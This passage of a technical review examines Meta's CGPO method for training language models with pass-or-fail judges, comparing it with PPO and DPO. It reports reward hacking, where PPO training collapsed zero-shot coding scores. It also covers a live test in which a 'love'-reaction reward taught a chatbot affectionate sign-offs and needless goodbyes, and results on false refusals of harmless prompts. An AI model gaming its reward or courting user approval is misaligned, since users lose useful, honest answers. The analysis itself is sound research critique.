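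CRPG's rule has the same form, with the preference score in place of brevity. The result is encouraging for CRPG if a high preference score is easier to get than a correct answer, which seems likely in math and code. However, the model in that experiment also received a separate reward for correctness. CRPG has no such reward, so a correct answer with a low preference score can receive almost no reward.

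### The convergence guarantee

Xu and colleagues support CRPG with a theorem. It states that, as training continues, the policy's reward approaches that of the best policy that always passes, and the probability of a failing response approaches zero. Both converge at a polynomial rate in the number of updates, though the theorem does not give the exponent.

The theorem applies only to a plain version of CRPG, without the KL factor or the subtracted mean. It assumes that the policy maximizing CRPG's objective never violates a constraint, and it also relies on "a few mild assumptions." The paper neither lists those assumptions nor includes a proof, so readers can't check the result.

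The stated assumption matters a lot because CRPG maximizes the average reward after setting failures to 0, and a policy that sometimes fails can have the highest average. Suppose a direct style of answering passes 80% of the time and receives a reward of 0.7 when it does, while a more careful style always passes but receives 0.5. The direct style averages 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so CRPG would push the model toward it, even though Equation 4 would require the careful style. The direct style would keep the higher average until its pass rate fell below about 71%.

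This conflict would not arise for a policy that could choose the best response to each prompt separately. Any passing response earns more than 0, so the best choice would always pass if a passing response existed. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and often can't identify its wrong answers, so trade-offs between styles like the one above may well arise.

In CRPG, a response that fails a constraint in effect loses the reward it would otherwise have earned. A learned penalty weight, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the policy misses its target. A 20% failure rate may be tolerable for paragraph counts but not for safety, and CRPG has no setting for treating the two differently within a task.

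### Combining the tasks

With several tasks, CGPO runs the loop for each one, collects a gradient from each, and adds them:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … + ρ_L g_L)

Here g₁ to g_L are the gradients from the L tasks, ρ₁ to ρ_L are fixed task weights, and α is the learning rate.

Adding gradients instead of rewards avoids combining conflicting goals into one score, but it still requires task weights. All tasks update the same parameters, so a gradient that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse "How to kill the lights". The task weights help determine which gradient prevails, but each task's influence also depends on how much its rewards vary, because CRPG subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the spread. A task in which half the responses fail therefore produces much larger gradients than one in which every response passes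 with a reward near 0.5.

A team must also choose a KL limit and a value of K for each task. Xu and colleagues used looser limits and more responses per prompt for instruction following, math and coding, where the judges are precise, than for general chat. The limits, K values and task weights add up to 15 settings for five tasks, which seems at odds with the paper's claim that CGPO needs no extensive tuning. The paper doesn't report these values, so no one can reproduce the run exactly.

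GDPO, a later method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, addresses a flaw in applying GRPO to a sum of rewards. Suppose a group contains two responses, and each can earn one point for each of two requirements. GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so the response that meets both requirements gets +1.41. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO.

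Rescaling of this kind would address the uneven spread between CGPO's tasks, although nobody appears to have tested the combination. The weights would still have to be chosen separately. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights while training a judge model with four rewards. It raises a reward's weight while that reward's average is below a target and lowers it once the average is above, but someone still has to set the four targets.

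## Results against PPO and DPO, and Meta's later use

Xu and colleagues trained a model with each of CGPO's three optimizers and compared the results with PPO and DPO. All five runs continued from the same 70-billion-parameter warm-up model. PPO and CGPO used the same batch size and ran for 600 updates. For the DPO baseline, Meta extended the warm-up to 14,000 steps.

Meta ran PPO on the same prompts as CGPO, but without judges and with a single reward model trained on the combined preference data for helpfulness, engagement and safety. This is a reasonable baseline, but Xu and colleagues did not test the weighted sum of reward models that they criticize when they argue for CGPO.

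Higher is better in this table, except in the last two rows:

| Benchmark | What it measures | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate against GPT-4 on 805 single-turn prompts | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Arena-Hard | Win rate on 500 difficult prompts from real users | 18.3% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 16.8% |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as length limits | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
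| MATH | Competition math problems | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | Writing Python functions, with no worked examples | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four-shot | The same, with four worked examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| MBPP, zero-shot | Entry-level Python tasks, with no worked examples | 49% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| MBPP, four-shot | The same, with four worked examples | 60% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
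| Engagement | Predicted user approval, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Safety violations | Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| False refusals | Refusals of harmless prompts | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

### The headline gains

According to the paper's abstract, CGPO beats PPO on seven benchmarks. No single model achieved all of those gains. The figures below are differences from PPO in percentage points:

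| Benchmark | Abstract | CRPG | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 18.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.5 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| IFEval | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MATH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| ARC | 2 | 2 | 0 |

CRRAFT produced the Arena-Hard gain, while CRPG produced the gains in math, coding and science questions. A team choosing one optimizer would therefore have to give up either some chat performance or some accuracy in math and code. Picking the better optimizer for each benchmark also gives CGPO more than one chance to beat a single PPO run.

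The abstract's AlpacaEval 2 figure of 7.4% does not match the gain from either optimizer. It could be CRRAFT's relative gain of 74% with a misplaced decimal point, but every other figure in the abstract is a difference in points.

CRPG's 5-point lead on HumanEval with worked examples could easily be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 164 problems and the lead amounts to about eight of them. The 2-point gain on MATH is harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to about 100 of 5,000 problems. The Arena-Hard gains are well outside the stated margins of error, which are about 2 points either way for each model. CRRAFT's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is also large, but it depends on the preferences of one GPT-4 judge, and Xu and colleagues do not report response lengths. Longer responses can inflate win rates of this kind.

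Xu and colleagues write that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform PPO and DPO across all benchmarks, but their full results contain several exceptions. CRRAFT scored 0.72 for engagement, below PPO's 0.81, and trailed both baselines on four-shot MBPP. CRPG scored one point below PPO on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, every method scored 75%.

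CODPO did worse than the warm-up model on IFEval (70% against 75%) and no better on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was almost 7 points below PPO's, which is hard to reconcile with the description of it as on par with or better than DPO and PPO on everything except IFEval.

### Safety violations and false refusals

CRPG cut false refusals from 16% in the warm-up model to 4%, the lowest rate of any method, but it also had the most safety violations, at 5%. CODPO showed the opposite pattern, with 1% violations and 24% false refusals. This looks like the trade-off between caution and helpfulness that CGPO was supposed to ease by giving harmful and harmless prompts separate rewards.

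All three CGPO runs used the same judges and reward models, so those alone do not determine where a model falls on this trade-off. The optimizer matters a great deal. The task weights may too, but the paper does not report them. CRRAFT gave the best balance, matching or narrowly beating both baselines on both measures.

The violation and refusal counts may be inaccurate because Meta used trained classifiers to produce them. The violation classifier was similar to Llama Guard, and CGPO's safety judge during training was Llama Guard 2. If the two share blind spots, the CGPO models may have learned to produce unsafe responses that both miss.

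### PPO's coding collapse

By the end of training, the PPO model solved only one of the 164 HumanEval problems without worked examples. The warm-up model had solved 15%. The MBPP score, also without worked examples, fell from 51% to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. They are probably right, although they do not show that the reward rose as the coding scores fell.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt reversed almost all of the drop in scores. The PPO model then scored 66% on HumanEval, 4 points below the warm-up model, and 62% on MBPP, 5 points above it, so it could still program. PPO had probably changed the form of the model's answers so that the scoring script no longer found a program it could run, and the worked examples restored the expected form. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues publish none of the failed responses.

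Scores from before any preference training support this. The fine-tuned model solved 9% of HumanEval problems without examples in the prompt and 62% with them, so the form of its answers was already a problem before PPO began.

The same reasoning makes CGPO's coding gains look less impressive. CRPG raised the zero-shot HumanEval score from 15% to 76%, but the four-shot score only from 70% to 71%, so most of the 61-point gain probably came from putting answers in a usable form rather than better programming. Longer DPO training, which used no judge, raised the zero-shot score to 59% and left the four-shot score at 70%.

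The collapse would matter to users if the PPO model answered coding requests with prose or broken programs. If it instead wrote working code in a layout that the script wasn't written to handle, the collapse was largely a measurement error.

The table also uses PPO's final checkpoint. Meta tested the model every 10 steps and could have kept an earlier version that still coded normally, but that version might have gained less on other tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues found the same difficulty with early stopping when they optimized two rewards at once.

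### Training without judges

Xu and colleagues also repeated the CRPG run without the judges, keeping everything else unchanged. After about 180 steps, the model's zero-shot coding scores began to fall, much as they had under PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-shot coding tests still rose, but considerably less than with judges.

Because only the judges changed, this result is much easier to interpret than the comparison with PPO, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that the judges work. Coding scores collapsed even though the run without judges kept CGPO's separate reward models, calibrated rewards and task-specific settings. Separating the tasks therefore does not prevent the collapse, and PPO's merged reward model is not needed to explain it. The helpfulness model apparently rewarded, or at least did not penalize, a change that made the code unusable. A unit-test judge prevents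 this because it passes only responses that contain code it can run.

The published comparison covers only math and coding, so it provides no evidence about the language-model judges for factuality, safety and refusals. Xu and colleagues removed all the judges together, so each one's contribution is also unknown.

### What the design cannot separate

The main comparison between CGPO and PPO changes the judges, reward models, optimizers and task-specific settings all at once. CGPO also had more information during reinforcement learning, because only it used the stored answers and unit tests. PPO trained on the same math problems, but its only signal about whether an answer was correct came from a reward model that could score 15 above −15.

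A fairer test would give PPO the same judges and set its reward to zero whenever they failed a response. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test. RLVR later worked well in math and code using only a correctness check, so much of CGPO's advantage on those tasks may come from checking the answers, and PPO with the same checks might have done about as well.

The paper does not test task separation on its own either. The natural experiment would keep the judges but replace the three reward models with the merged one, or with a weighted sum. Conflicting goals were half of the reason for developing CGPO, but without this experiment the paper offers little direct evidence that its solution to them works. The run without judges kept the tasks separate, so it might have helped, but Xu and colleagues did not publish its results for chat, safety or refusals.

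Several benchmarks also resemble the training tasks. Meta based its synthetic instruction prompts on the approach behind IFEval, and its other prompts included ARC questions and the training problems from MATH and GSM8K. PPO used the same prompts, but only CGPO used a checker on the answers during training, so its gains may not carry over to tasks that have no checker.

The engagement score is the weakest measure in the table because Meta calculated it with the same predictor that had labeled the engagement reward model's training data. CRPG and PPO both raised the score from the warm-up model's 0.59 to 0.81, which shows that they could optimize for the predictor but not that people would like the responses more.

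Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary noticeably with the random seed, so differences of a point or two between methods may not be reproducible.

### Live tests of a "love" reward

Meta later tested an engagement reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with "love", a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team, several of whom also co-wrote the CGPO paper, then used CRRAFT to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three tasks (helpfulness, safety and love), each with its own prompts and reward model.

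Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions with different weights on love. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in the live chatbot.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
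| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase, roughly 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to each version, and one user may send many prompts.

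Helpfulness fell moderately, from 1.53 to 1.28. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this drop means people would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. Response length barely changed, so longer answers do not explain the extra hearts. The main change was a more cheerful tone.

The models also learned affectionate sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending love!" Users often give a heart to the last message of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest love weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

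Han and colleagues describe their method as a variant of Mixture of Judges, but they appear to have used no pass-or-fail judges. They describe training with reward models, selection of the best of four responses and a KL penalty, and say they mixed the objectives linearly. To address the goodbyes in future work, they suggest optimizing for love only when the helpfulness score is high, which is the kind of constraint CGPO was designed to enforce.

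The sign-offs therefore show a risk of separating tasks without judges, not a failure of CGPO's judges. Only the love model scored responses to the love prompts, so the reward did not penalize a needless goodbye. Adding a helpfulness score on those prompts might have discouraged it, although CGPO was meant to replace this kind of mixed reward.

The live test is better evidence about users than the engagement score in the CGPO paper. But it doesn't show whether CGPO beats PPO, because the baseline was another CRRAFT model.

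### Self-correction and attempts at reproduction

Zhao and colleagues used CGPO in their work on self-correction in math, but only to filter out problems without a correct response. Their models write a solution, check it, and try again if the check finds an error. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 65.8% to 77.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RAFT without self-correction reached 74.2%, so self-correction accounts for only part of the gain.

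They also tried an optimizer that learns from incorrect responses as well as correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 87.2% with this optimizer, compared with 77.6% with the RAFT version. This is consistent with CRPG's lead over CRRAFT in math and coding, since CRRAFT also ignores incorrect responses. However, the same model had scored 88.9% before this training when Zhao and colleagues tested it with its original chat format, so much of the apparent improvement was probably the model regaining performance it had lost when the format changed.

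Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a reproduction of the CGPO results. Two days after the paper came out, a developer proposed adding the method to Hugging Face's TRL library (gaetanlop (2024), in *[CGPO] Add support for Constrained Generative Policy Optimization*). A member of the TRL team replied that the open datasets should make it possible to check the code against the paper's training curves. The developer warned that this might be difficult without Hugging Face's computing cluster because some of the judges were large.

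On November 18, 2024, TRL accepted the same developer's code for combining verdicts, submitted as *Mixture of judges* (2024). Neither discussion includes results from a training run. A full reproduction would also need Meta's safety annotations and user feedback, which are not among the public datasets the paper cites. The math and coding experiments would be the easiest to repeat because their prompts, answers and unit tests are public.
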